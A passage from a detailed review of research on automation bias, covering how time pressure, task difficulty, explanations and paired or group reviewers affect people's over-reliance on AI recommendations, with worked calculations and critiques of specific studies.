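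However, the measure can rise without any extra reliance. Suppose an expert says 30% in the first round, the AI says 50%, and the expert ignores it but happens to say 35% two weeks later. The formula gives 0.25, and it would still give 0.17 if the second estimate were 25%, which is further from the advice. If hurried estimates vary more from one occasion to the next, some of the apparent increase in reliance could be noise. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how much of it was. If hurried experts did rely more on the AI, that may have been sensible, since their own estimates were worse when they were in a hurry.

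Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) found in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* that experts followed the AI more closely when its estimate resembled their own mistaken first estimate. The researchers had also expected time pressure to strengthen this tendency, but it became weaker, although overall reliance on the AI increased. Perhaps hurried experts spent less effort comparing the AI's number with their own and gave it similar weight whether or not the two agreed.

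### Timers, queues and money

Some of the harm may come from feeling rushed, even when people have time left. In the alien task, participants with a timer spent 41 seconds on puzzles for which the timer recommended 60, although they were free to take longer. Crowdworkers who had 30 seconds to judge whether online reviews were genuine also rushed, although most had plenty of time to spare. Some said they had just gone with the AI's answer.

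These crowdworkers gave a first answer before seeing the AI's advice. The time limit made them less able to tell good advice from bad. They were less likely to switch to the AI's answer when only the AI was right, and less likely to keep their own answer when only they were right.

When the experimenters instead presented mistakes as a loss of pay, participants spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice. This fits the idea that people put more effort into checking when errors cost them more, but participants' accuracy hardly changed. The task was hard enough that some admitted to guessing, and extra effort helps little when people don't know what to look for.

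Better information about a recommendation may not make up for a short deadline. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had participants accept or reject a system's advice on which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. When participants had 12 seconds instead of 25, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. A more transparent display improved accuracy but did not reduce the harm from the shorter deadline, perhaps because people need time to read the extra information.

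At work, time pressure often comes from a queue. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, recreated this in a laboratory by varying how quickly customers arrived. Participants recommended jokes to customers with the help of a better algorithm, a worse one or none. They were more willing to take the algorithm's advice when the load was high and when the algorithm was better. Compared with participants who had no algorithm, those with the better one made better recommendations and those with the worse one did slightly worse. This resembles Rice's result, although the task was very different and a bad recommendation did little harm.

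However, following the advice did not necessarily save time. The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* describes the study of roughly 400 people and reports that participants were reluctant to use the algorithm's recommendations to make fast decisions. A manager who sets a quota assuming that a system will speed everyone up may create time pressure that the system does not relieve.

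### Whether long series of cases cause over-reliance

Most of these experiments give people dozens or hundreds of similar cases, which is tedious. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues raised the possibility that this tedium produces over-reliance. If so, the experiments would exaggerate how often people accept wrong advice in jobs where they consult a system only occasionally.

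In one study, 47 participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options. An AI model suggested an answer and was wrong on one in every five biographies. Some participants did all 50 in one session. The others received five at a time on their phones, with at least an hour between sets.

Participants became more over-reliant as the session went on. In the researchers' regression, the share who accepted the wrong suggestion rose by about 1.5 percentage points with each set of five biographies, or about 13 points from the first set to the last. In the group without explanations, the time spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10, although they had no deadline. People working through a long series seem to speed up on their own, and may end up checking as little as people with a timer.

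If tiredness was the cause, splitting the task into short sessions should have prevented this, but it made no clear difference overall. Over-reliance fell slightly across the short sessions for participants who saw only the AI's answer and rose for those who also saw an explanation. With 47 people spread over four conditions, both trends are weak evidence. Participants also complained about having to do so many sessions, so the short sessions may have been just as tiresome. Alternatively, people may come to trust a system that is usually right, however the researchers schedule the cases. Zhang and colleagues leave the question open.

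The objection is weaker against experiments on time pressure, because they compare two groups. When both groups see the same number of cases, as in the luggage experiments, boredom affects both and cannot by itself explain a difference between them. The objection is stronger against the second alien experiment, because everyone worked for 20 minutes. Participants with the timer therefore completed about 13 more puzzles, and their average puzzle came about six or seven places later in the series.

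That probably explains very little of the result. If over-reliance rose as fast as it did in the biography task, six or seven extra cases would add about two percentage points, while the timer added 18. The rate could be higher for logic puzzles, but it would have to be about nine times as high to explain the whole difference.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once we compare the system's accuracy with what people can achieve in the time available. Participants working alone in the second alien experiment scored 66% without a timer and 51% with one, while the AI scored 70% in both conditions. The AI's advantage therefore grew from 4 points to 19, so participants had more reason to follow it. In the luggage task, people working alone with 5 or 10 seconds were on average slightly more accurate than the system, so time pressure gave them much less reason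 to defer to it.

However, this comparison uses average accuracy. Better average accuracy under time pressure is of little use to an organisation that employs reviewers mainly to catch rare and serious errors.

Expertise may matter too, but the evidence is weak. Among the pathologists, each step up in experience, for instance from 5 to 10 years to 10 to 15, was associated with a drop of 0.06 in reliance. The countdown raised reliance by the same amount. None of these experiments gave novices and experts the same task with the same deadlines, so we don't know whether experience protects people from time pressure or makes them rely less on the system in general. A 10-second limit was also less of a problem for the pathologists than it would be for most people, because they routinely make quick visual estimates in their work.

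*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a task people leave to AI. In the study, 40 experienced developers had either one hour or four to build a web application, using any AI tools they liked. A language model estimated how many steps each developer would have needed without AI, and the score is the share of those steps saved. A developer who took 10 steps instead of 16 would score (16 − 10) ÷ 16, or 0.375. The average was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four, so hurried developers left more of the work to the AI. They also reused its output more directly, with less back-and-forth.

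The more usual measures did not differ clearly between the two groups. AI-written code made up about 15% of the retained code in the one-hour group and 5% in the four-hour group, but with only 20 people in each, the difference could be due to chance. Self-reported mental load was almost identical. Someone using only these measures might have concluded that the deadline made no difference.

Padmakumar and colleagues took it as known that time pressure increases reliance, based on earlier research that included the alien and pathology experiments, and used this effect to check whether their score worked. If the score had not differed between the groups, they would have had reason to doubt the score. The study is therefore not independent evidence of the effect. The score measures how much work people hand over, not whether they accept wrong output.

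A military experiment shows how an unsuitable measure can hide an effect. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers in Brussels played drone operators and decided whether to attack. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, and in some parts of the experiment an AI recommended a decision after they had read the scenario. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, in 2% of those where it was clearly wrong, and in 60% of the moral dilemmas, where an attack endangered civilians or infrastructure but holding back could endanger allied troops. The researchers report no effect of either the time limit or the AI on these shares.

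Hurried participants may still have followed the AI more than the others did. If it recommended attacking in half of the dilemmas and holding back in the rest, participants could have followed every recommendation under time pressure and decided for themselves otherwise, with about the same share of attacks in both conditions. Detecting a change in reliance requires knowing how often participants agreed with the AI, and detecting over-reliance requires knowing how often they agreed when it was wrong. The researchers report neither, nor how accurate the AI was.

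Participants did feel less responsible when they had the AI or less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and 73 with 15 seconds to decide and 71 with 4. A deadline could therefore weaken checking by reducing people's sense of responsibility as well as by leaving them less time. But the two-point drop with the shorter deadline is small on this scale, and it had no visible effect on participants' decisions.

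## Harder cases and recommendations that are hard to check

A case can be too complex for a reviewer to tell whether a recommendation is right, even with no deadline. People call cases complex for at least three reasons, and each affects checking differently.

### Three kinds of complexity

Some cases are hard because they contain many pieces of information that interact. A pharmacist reviewing a patient's medicines has ten pairs of drugs to check for interactions if the patient takes five drugs, and 45 pairs if the patient takes ten. Each pair is easy to look up, so the difficulty is the amount of work, and a pharmacist with enough time can check them all.

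Other cases are uncertain even to someone who has read everything. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial cannot tell from the file whether this person will return to court. If 70% of defendants with the same record return, a judge who releases them all will be wrong about 30% of them, and more time with the file won't reduce those errors.

Recommendations can also be hard to check, and this may have little to do with how hard the decision was to make. Suppose an insurer wants to know whether anyone has submitted the same invoice twice. A set of 10,000 invoices contains about 50 million pairs, far too many for a person to compare. But if a system flags two invoices as duplicates, a reviewer can open both and see within a minute whether it is right, so this decision is hard to make but easy to check. The judge's decision is hard both to make and to check, because the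 judge can compare a system's forecast only with another forecast.

Sometimes only one of a system's possible answers is easy to check. If a system searches for duplicates, a reviewer can easily check one that it reports, but would have to repeat the whole search to find one that it missed. Reviewers of such a system could catch nearly all of its false alarms and still make many omission errors.

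Under the checking rule described earlier, interacting information mainly makes a check take more time and effort, while uncertainty lowers the chance that the check will reveal an error. Extra time or higher pay can make up for the added effort, but neither can provide information that is missing from the file.

### Counting crowds

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) tested whether people rely more on advice when a task is harder. In three online experiments, about 1,500 participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, received advice and then estimated again. Each participant saw five easy and five hard photographs, with crowds ranging from 15 people to 5,000. Each easy photograph was an enlarged corner of a hard one, so the two kinds looked alike except for the number of people.

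Some of the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images, and some as the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the true number, so only the label differed.

In the first experiment, the weight of advice was about 0.13 higher on hard photographs than on easy ones when the advice came from the crowd, and about 0.17 higher when it came from the algorithm. In the second, participants received both kinds of advice, and they gave the two about equal weight on easy photographs but gave the algorithm more on hard ones. In all three experiments, difficulty increased the weight of the algorithm's advice by about 0.04 more than it increased the weight of the crowd's. The effect of difficulty was therefore much larger than the difference the label made to that effect.

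None of this was over-reliance. Because the advice was always right, participants who moved further towards it also moved closer to the truth.

In the third experiment, the advice was wrong half of the time, giving twice the true number. Participants gave correct advice about 0.11 more weight than wrong advice when it came from the crowd, and over 0.14 more when it came from the algorithm. But the way the researchers coded their regression implies that this difference shrank by about 0.15 on hard photographs, to almost nothing.

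Someone who has counted 15 people in a photograph knows that a recommendation of 30 is wrong, but nobody can count 5,000, so a recommendation of 10,000 may seem as plausible as the true number. If so, difficulty both increased reliance and took away people's ability to tell good advice from bad. Bogert and colleagues conclude only that participants responded to difficulty and quality together.

The paper also cites earlier studies with conflicting results. One found that difficulty made no difference to people's preference for algorithms, and another found that people relied on algorithms less as tasks got harder. Counting people in a photograph has a correct answer and requires no judgement about values, so the paper's result may not carry over to decisions that require such judgement.

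### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds. In most of these, they gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

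Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Harder rounds raised the rate by 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from the AI and by 4.1 points when it came from the analyst. The difference between these increases could be due to chance, so the experiment does not support the finding that difficulty increases reliance on algorithms more than on people.

The effect is larger than it looks because the advice contradicted only about half of all first answers. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice would be right or wrong, so this share did not depend on how good the first answers were. If people switched only when the advice contradicted them, greater difficulty raised switching in those cases by seven or eight percentage points.

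The cause of the increase is less clear. The harder rounds combined a shorter time limit (7 seconds instead of 10) with aircraft whose features were harder to see, and they always came after the easier ones. Time pressure, missing information or tiredness could each have made people switch more. The easier rounds were also hard for some participants. In the five practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants got an average of only 2.65 right, hardly better than guessing.

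People's sense of their own ability also affected how much they switched. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched in more than 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. This fits an earlier finding by Parkes that people rely on a decision aid more when a task feels difficult, whether or not it is objectively complex. A reviewer who mistakes a complex case for a simple one may therefore not turn to the system for help.

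### The West Point repetition

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the original survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

The researchers counted errors only in the easier rounds. In the harder ones, a feature needed to identify the aircraft could be completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice. Part of the extra switching originally found in harder rounds may therefore have been a reasonable response to missing information rather than commission errors, which require available evidence against the recommendation.

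Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, where nobody could make this mistake. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, according to the researchers' statistical model.

Cadets and the public rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% and 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. But the researchers count advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, and judging by the totals, they seem to have included rounds where the participant's first answer was already correct. Someone who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected the advice. The percentages are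 shares of all rounds, and only about half of the rounds had correct advice, so taken literally, they would mean that people rejected roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations.

The lower rate of commission errors among cadets is more convincing, though its cause is uncertain. Cadets knew more about AI, but they were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. The difference in commission errors remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI. But five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment may not have fully accounted for it.

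Both groups responded to AI and human advice in much the same way. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch if they read that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, while this made almost no difference to the comparison group. The analysis of errors left out the harder rounds, so we don't know whether cadets would keep their advantage on cases that are hard to check.

### Relying more on advice but still too little

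*Leaving money on the table* (2025) suggests that harder tasks don't lead people to rely too much on advice, even if they rely on it more. Its 127 participants performed a signal-detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. The researchers varied task difficulty and the aid's reliability between participants, then compared participants' performance with the best possible use of the aid.

Participants always fell short of that ideal, which substantially reduced accuracy. The shortfall was greatest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was most difficult. The researchers attribute this pattern to people not increasing their dependence on the aid enough when it is better or the task is harder.

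People can rely more on advice and still rely on it too little. Suppose an assessor and a system both estimate repair costs. If their errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight of advice that gives the most accurate final estimate is:

best weight = h² ÷ (h² + s²)

Here h is the assessor's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) and s is the system's. The table uses invented numbers.

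| | Simple claim | Complicated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor's typical error alone | €1,000 | €3,000 |
| System's typical error | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Best weight of advice | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Weight the assessor gives | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Typical error of the final estimate | €720 | €1,340 |
| Lowest typical error possible | €710 | €950 |

The assessor gives the system's figure more weight on the complicated claim than on the simple one, but the ideal weight increases much more. The assessor does almost as well as possible on the simple claim, but would have done better on the complicated one by copying the system's figure.

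This conclusion depends on the system being just as accurate on complicated claims. If its typical error also tripled, the best weight would still be 0.5, and the assessor's 0.6 would be slightly too high. In an experiment, researchers can make a task harder for people without making the system less accurate. But at work, unusual cases may be hard for both people and the system, and a reviewer who knows only the system's average accuracy can't tell how much to rely on it in those cases.

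People may also favour their own information more generally. In both studies reported in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, decision makers gave more weight to their own private information than to advice from a human or an AI.

People who rely too little on recommendations on average can still accept wrong ones. If a reviewer can't tell which recommendations are wrong, as with Reviewer B in the earlier example, more trust leads them to reject fewer correct recommendations but accept more wrong ones, and less trust has the opposite effect.

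### Verification complexity

Lyell and Coiera (2017) examined this problem in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a systematic review of experiments. Verification complexity is how much a person has to look up, keep in mind and combine to tell whether a system is right. It is low for a pilot who can check an altitude warning by glancing at the altimeter, and high for a doctor who has to weigh a suggested diagnosis against symptoms, test results, the patient's history and several other possible diseases.

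Earlier researchers, including Parasuraman and Manzey, had mostly linked failures to check automation with multitasking. Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in people doing a single task, typically a diagnostic one where verification was complex. Giving reviewers fewer tasks may therefore not be enough if each recommendation takes a lot of mental effort to verify.

The review compared experiments that differed in many other ways, including their participants and systems, so it can't show that verification complexity caused the errors. Lyell and other colleagues tested task complexity directly in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* and found that it had no effect on automation bias. This may be because a longer or more complicated prescribing task does not necessarily make any single alert harder to verify.

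Fok and Weld (2023, *In search of verifiability*) argue that an explanation of an AI recommendation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify whether the recommendation is correct, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification. In their view, a clear description of the AI's reasoning is not enough, because a person can understand how a system reached its answer without knowing whether the answer is right.

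### Explanations on easy and hard decisions

Experimental results seem to conflict on whether explanations help with harder decisions. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance on harder mazes if the explanations made the AI's answer easy to verify. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found that explanations helped with easy decisions but not with hard ones.

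The two groups meant different things by difficulty. A large maze takes more effort than a small one, but it has a single solution that anyone can find by persisting. Zhang and colleagues wanted to study decisions that take about the same effort but have several plausible answers. They compare these decisions to reading medical images, which may be equally complex even though the diagnosis is clear in some and doubtful in others.

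Their 200 participants did the same kind of task as in the earlier study of long series of cases. They matched biographies to one of five professions, and an AI model suggested an answer. For 97 participants, the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced the model and those that counted most against its answer. The analysis covered 14 biographies on which the AI was wrong. Participants saw five of these with the AI's answer, along with 14 others on which it was right, so its accuracy in the experiment was about 74%.

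The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI:

difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most popular answer − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

The score is 0 if everyone chooses the same profession and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all five. The score is 0.5 if 60% choose the same one. Biographies that scored below 0.25 counted as easy and those above 0.5 as hard. The table shows how often a typical participant chose the AI's wrong answer, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' models.

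| Difficulty | Without AI | AI's answer only | AI's answer and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard | 51% | 74% | 77% |

When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, agreement with it rose from 21% on easy biographies to 74% on hard ones. Much of this increase was not due to the AI, because about half of the participants chose the same wrong answer on hard biographies without its help. Measuring over-reliance without accounting for people's unaided answers would therefore exaggerate the effect of difficulty.

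A rough calculation can correct for this. If we assume that seeing the AI's answer never made anyone less likely to choose it, then among people who would otherwise have answered differently, about 18% adopted the AI's answer on easy biographies and about 46% on hard ones. With highlighted words, the figures are about 9% and 52%. So people did become more susceptible to the AI's mistakes as decisions got harder, and the highlighting seems to have protected them only on the easy ones.

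One easy biography described a woman with a degree in elementary education who had started her career at an elementary school. The AI labelled her a professor, but most readers could see that she was a teacher. One hard biography described a woman with a degree in psychology and a doctorate in organisational behaviour who had been a professor of public policy for ten years. The AI again answered "professor", but the dataset listed "psychologist" as the correct answer. A careful reader could easily agree with the AI. Accepting its answer counts as over-reliance in this experiment, but it is hardly automation bias, because the biography contains no clear evidence against that answer.

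The evidence that explanations help on easy decisions is moderate. The explanation's effect varied with difficulty, and this variation was statistically significant. But when the researchers analyzed easy, medium and hard biographies separately, they found no clear difference between the two AI groups in how much the AI increased agreement with its wrong answers. The study also used only three easy and three hard biographies, so one unusual text could have affected the results. The apparent harm on hard decisions was three percentage points and could well be due to chance.

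Participants did not seem to notice that they relied on the AI more for hard decisions. Ninety-one of them later rated how much they had thought about its answer when it was wrong, and these ratings did not clearly vary with difficulty. If reviewers at work are similar, asking them how much a system influenced them may not reveal where they over-rely on it.

### When an explanation helps people check

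An explanation can help a reviewer detect errors only if it tends to look different when the recommendation is wrong. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and its explanations look convincing in 95% of the cases where it is right but only 20% of those where it is wrong. A recommendation with a convincing explanation is then about 98% likely to be right, compared with 36% for one with an unconvincing explanation, so the reviewer knows which cases need a closer look.

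If the explanations also look convincing in 95% of the cases where the system is wrong, the chance that the recommendation is right remains 90% whether or not the reviewer finds the explanation convincing. A convincing explanation therefore gives the reviewer no good reason to feel more certain. If the reviewer feels more certain anyway, the explanation has made the recommendation more persuasive but no easier to check.

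An explanation must also take less effort to check than the task takes to do. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes how Vasconcelos and colleagues used this idea to interpret earlier experiments. On easy tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, explanations made little difference because people could do the task themselves just as easily. On hard tasks, the explanations were often as complex as the task. Developers have few techniques that make checking an answer much easier than working it out.

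A path drawn through a maze meets both conditions. Following the line is quicker than finding a way out, and a line that crosses a wall is plainly wrong. Highlighted words in a biography are less useful. The word "research", for example, might count in favour of "professor" whether the person is a professor or a psychologist. Readers need some idea of the person's profession before they can decide whether the highlighted words justify the answer. When a biography is easy, they have one, and the highlighting may show them where the model went wrong.

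This suggests that the same explanation could help an expert check a recommendation but merely persuade a novice. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yin in which explanations of this kind led participants to rely on recommendations more appropriately in a task they knew a lot about, but not in one they knew less about. However, the study compared two different tasks, so something other than knowledge could explain the result.

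Research with clinicians also suggests that it helps to have one's own view. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, explanations led users to think for longer when they disagreed with the model. The same paper cites evidence that explanations can give a false impression of correctness and make people less vigilant. Both effects are plausible because someone who disagrees has a reason to look for a flaw in the explanation, while someone with no opinion may take it as confirmation that the model is right.

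A reviewer can feel that a case has become easier without having checked it well. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even in cases where they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases, and they became worse at judging when they were right.

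For difficult decisions, Zhang and colleagues suggest giving people information about the case or the subject rather than about how the model works. They point to a system that accompanies its recommendations with references to medical literature, which clinicians already use to check colleagues' suggestions. A doctor can assess a study of similar patients independently of the AI. But assessing a study takes longer than looking at highlighted words, and a doctor who sees the reference without opening it may trust the recommendation more without having checked anything.

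## Two people watching the same system

Airlines put two pilots in the cockpit, and many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, partly in the hope that one will catch what the other misses.

If two people each miss half of a system's errors, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same error only a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5). Engineers use the same reasoning to justify backup components. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey give the example of two independent components that each fail one time in ten, so both fail together only one time in a hundred.

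Two people watching the same system, unlike two components, often miss errors for the same reason. Suppose neither person looks beyond the system's output for 40% of errors, and each independently misses a sixth of the rest. Each person then misses half of all errors, and about 42% get past both of them, compared with 25% if all their misses were independent.

People may also check less because they have a partner. If that raised each person's miss rate from 50% to 71%, the pair would miss half of the errors, as many as one person working alone, even if their misses were unrelated. The calculation also assumes that one objection is enough to stop a recommendation. If a recommendation stands unless both people object, two people who each miss half of the errors will let 75% of them through.

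### The crew experiment

Skitka's NASA-funded group tested whether a second person helps, using a shorter version of the flight task described earlier. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. The computer aid again gave no alert for six events and gave six wrong instructions.

The experimenters randomly picked one student in each pair to be the pilot, who tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map while working through 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

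On average, crews made 1.85 of six possible omission errors and 3.25 of six possible commission errors. Having a second person made no statistically significant difference to either rate.

Skitka gives only averages that combine students working alone with pairs. If partners' misses had been independent, the overall average of 3.25 commission errors would imply roughly 3.9 for students working alone and 2.6 for pairs. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would probably have detected a gap that large, but it could easily have missed a gap of half an error. The result is therefore good evidence against the full benefit expected from independent misses, but weaker evidence against a modest benefit.

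The experimenters also varied the training. They told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and a second group that they must. A third group also had to verify every instruction, and learned what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them. This third group averaged 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.31 for the group told they must check and 3.84 for the group told they could. Skitka counts 3.31 as no improvement over 3.84. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction, which made no difference.

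Learning about automation bias did not reduce omission errors, probably because a wrong instruction at least gives people a moment to check, while a silent failure can be caught only if they keep watching when nothing seems to be happening. Even the third group followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the experimenters tested everyone straight after training, when the warning was fresh.

NASA researchers ran a companion simulator study with professional pilots, who also showed automation bias. Every crew had two members, so we can't tell from this study whether a second pilot reduced the errors. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), the published article on the student experiment, concludes that teams and people working alone were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

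The experiment made it hard for a second person to prevent errors. The co-pilots were busy with arithmetic, and only the pilot pressed the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a wrong instruction had to speak up before the pilot acted on it. The participants were again students, and the aid was a simple message display from the 1990s. A colleague with time to check the instructions and the power to block a decision might do better.

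### Loafing or a shared cue

One proposed cause is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when sharing it with others. In an earlier experiment that Skitka describes, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors when spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. But other research found that people often perform familiar tasks better when someone else is present. Another proposed cause is that both crew members waited for the same cue, the aid's announcement, so its failure caused both of them to fail.

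The crew experiment can't distinguish these causes because, as Cymek and colleagues point out, Skitka's group did not measure how much each person monitored. The scores would look the same whether both students made less effort, both waited for the aid, or the co-pilot was busy with multiplication.

In a follow-up study by Skitka, seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer and gauges indicated faults in different engines. When they knew how reliable each source was, most followed the more reliable one and showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people in the flight task made commission errors because they had not looked at the gauges, rather than because they had looked and dismissed them. If so, a co-pilot who reads out the gauges should help, but one who waits for the aid, as the pilot does, should not.

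Cymek and colleagues measured individual checking directly. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant, where one task was to supervise an automated process. Participants could verify each of its 144 diagnoses by opening two readings. Some did this task alone, while others believed they shared it with a partner at the next workstation and that only the team's result would count. A partition separated the partners, and they were not allowed to talk.

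On average, people working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses, and people with a partner each checked 85. The gap grew over the 48 minutes. Between them, two partners checked 125 different diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone.

This looks like loafing, with each person checking less, rather than partners skipping the same cases. If two people had each checked as often as the solo participants and chosen their cases independently, together they would have covered about 137 diagnoses. If each had checked 85, they would have covered about 119, slightly fewer than the real pairs did. The partners' checks therefore overlapped no more than chance would predict.

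With only about nine pairs, the experiment could have missed a real team advantage. The automation also never failed, so the experiment measured how often people checked it, not how many errors they caught. Participants with a partner did not report clearly lower motivation than those working alone, which suggests that an employer could not detect loafing by asking workers about their motivation.

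*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two similar experiments in which the automation did fail. People with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. When people with a partner expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. This is the clearest evidence that loafing was the problem, because only the expected feedback changed.

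The damage from loafing depends on how well people find failures when working alone. If one person alone would find 60% of failures and loafing cuts that by a quarter, to 45%, two partners would still find about 70% between them, provided that their misses are independent. But if one person alone would find 89%, the same cut would leave two partners finding no more than one person working alone.

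### Groups that have to agree

Some decisions need a group's agreement, which changes how much one person's doubts count. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 individuals with 92 groups of two or three people. Participants, recruited online, read short profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They also saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that several US states have used. Groups discussed each case in a chatroom until everyone chose the same answer.

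| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the algorithm | 60% | 73% |
| Over-reliance | 53% | 68% |
| Under-reliance | 37% | 24% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the algorithm more often than individuals did, both when it was right (76% against 63%) and when it was wrong (68% against 53%). They were no better at telling good advice from bad. Groups followed correct predictions 8 percentage points more often than incorrect ones, compared with 10 points for individuals. The difference in accuracy between groups and individuals could be due to chance.

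One reason may be that some groups, according to the chat logs, used the algorithm as a tiebreaker when members could not persuade one another. One participant wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". In a yes-or-no decision, this rule favours the algorithm, because a pair overrules it only when both members disagree with it. If each member of a pair accepted 53% of wrong predictions and the algorithm settled every disagreement, the pair would accept 78%. The same rule would cut the rejection of correct predictions from 37% to 14%. The real groups also accepted more wrong predictions and rejected fewer correct ones, but the changes were smaller, and many groups settled their disagreements in other ways.

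Groups did have some advantages. They were more confident than individuals when they rightly overruled the algorithm. Individuals were 14 points less accurate for Black defendants than for white ones, but in groups the gap was only about 2 points. Chiang and colleagues suggest that a group is more likely to reject a recommendation when one member strongly disagrees with it.

The task gave participants little useful information. In a pilot study, people without the algorithm got only 47.5% of the cases right, and the algorithm was right on about 57%. Groups with expertise might argue more and defer less. The group members were also anonymous strangers. The comparison was not perfectly random, because 22 of the 93 individuals had originally been assigned to groups that failed to form. In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju also studied pairs using AI on complex and uncertain tasks.

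A built-in critic may help groups that defer too easily to an AI. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a language model joined group discussions of similar cases. When it argued against the AI's recommendation and responded to what members wrote, groups relied on the AI more appropriately, mainly on cases like those in the AI's training data. Arguing against the group's majority had no clear effect. Groups with the interactive critic of the AI made the best decisions but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so an organisation that chose a version by staff satisfaction might drop the most effective one.

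Professional teams can also use an algorithm well. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in a US child protection agency, where teams of about five decide which reported families to investigate. For some cases, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's risk of being removed to foster care. Children in these cases had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams investigated about the same share of families.

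The workers did not simply follow the score, and their notes suggest that it drew their attention to information the algorithm lacked, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. They also knew what the caller had alleged, whereas Chiang's participants had only a short profile. A score from 1 to 20 may also be less tempting as a tiebreaker because it doesn't specify a decision.

But teams handled the cases in both arms of the trial, so although the trial shows that the algorithm helped teams, it did not test whether teams oversee an algorithm better than individuals do. Grimon and Mills found larger improvements in equity in bigger teams, but the agency did not assign workers to teams at random.

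### Double reading in breast screening

Breast screening provides the strongest case for having a second person. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* cites earlier research in which two readers found a larger share of cancers than one. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes Germany's programme, where two radiologists first read the images independently, then discuss the case with a head radiologist if either finds something suspicious. One radiologist's suspicion is therefore enough for the case to be reviewed again, whereas in Chiang's groups a lone doubter had to persuade the others.

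In some screening programmes, the second reader can see the first reader's decision, as *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* notes. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues studied this arrangement in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either an AI model or one of five radiologists marked the suspicious areas first. Four other radiologists then saw the marks and made the final decision.

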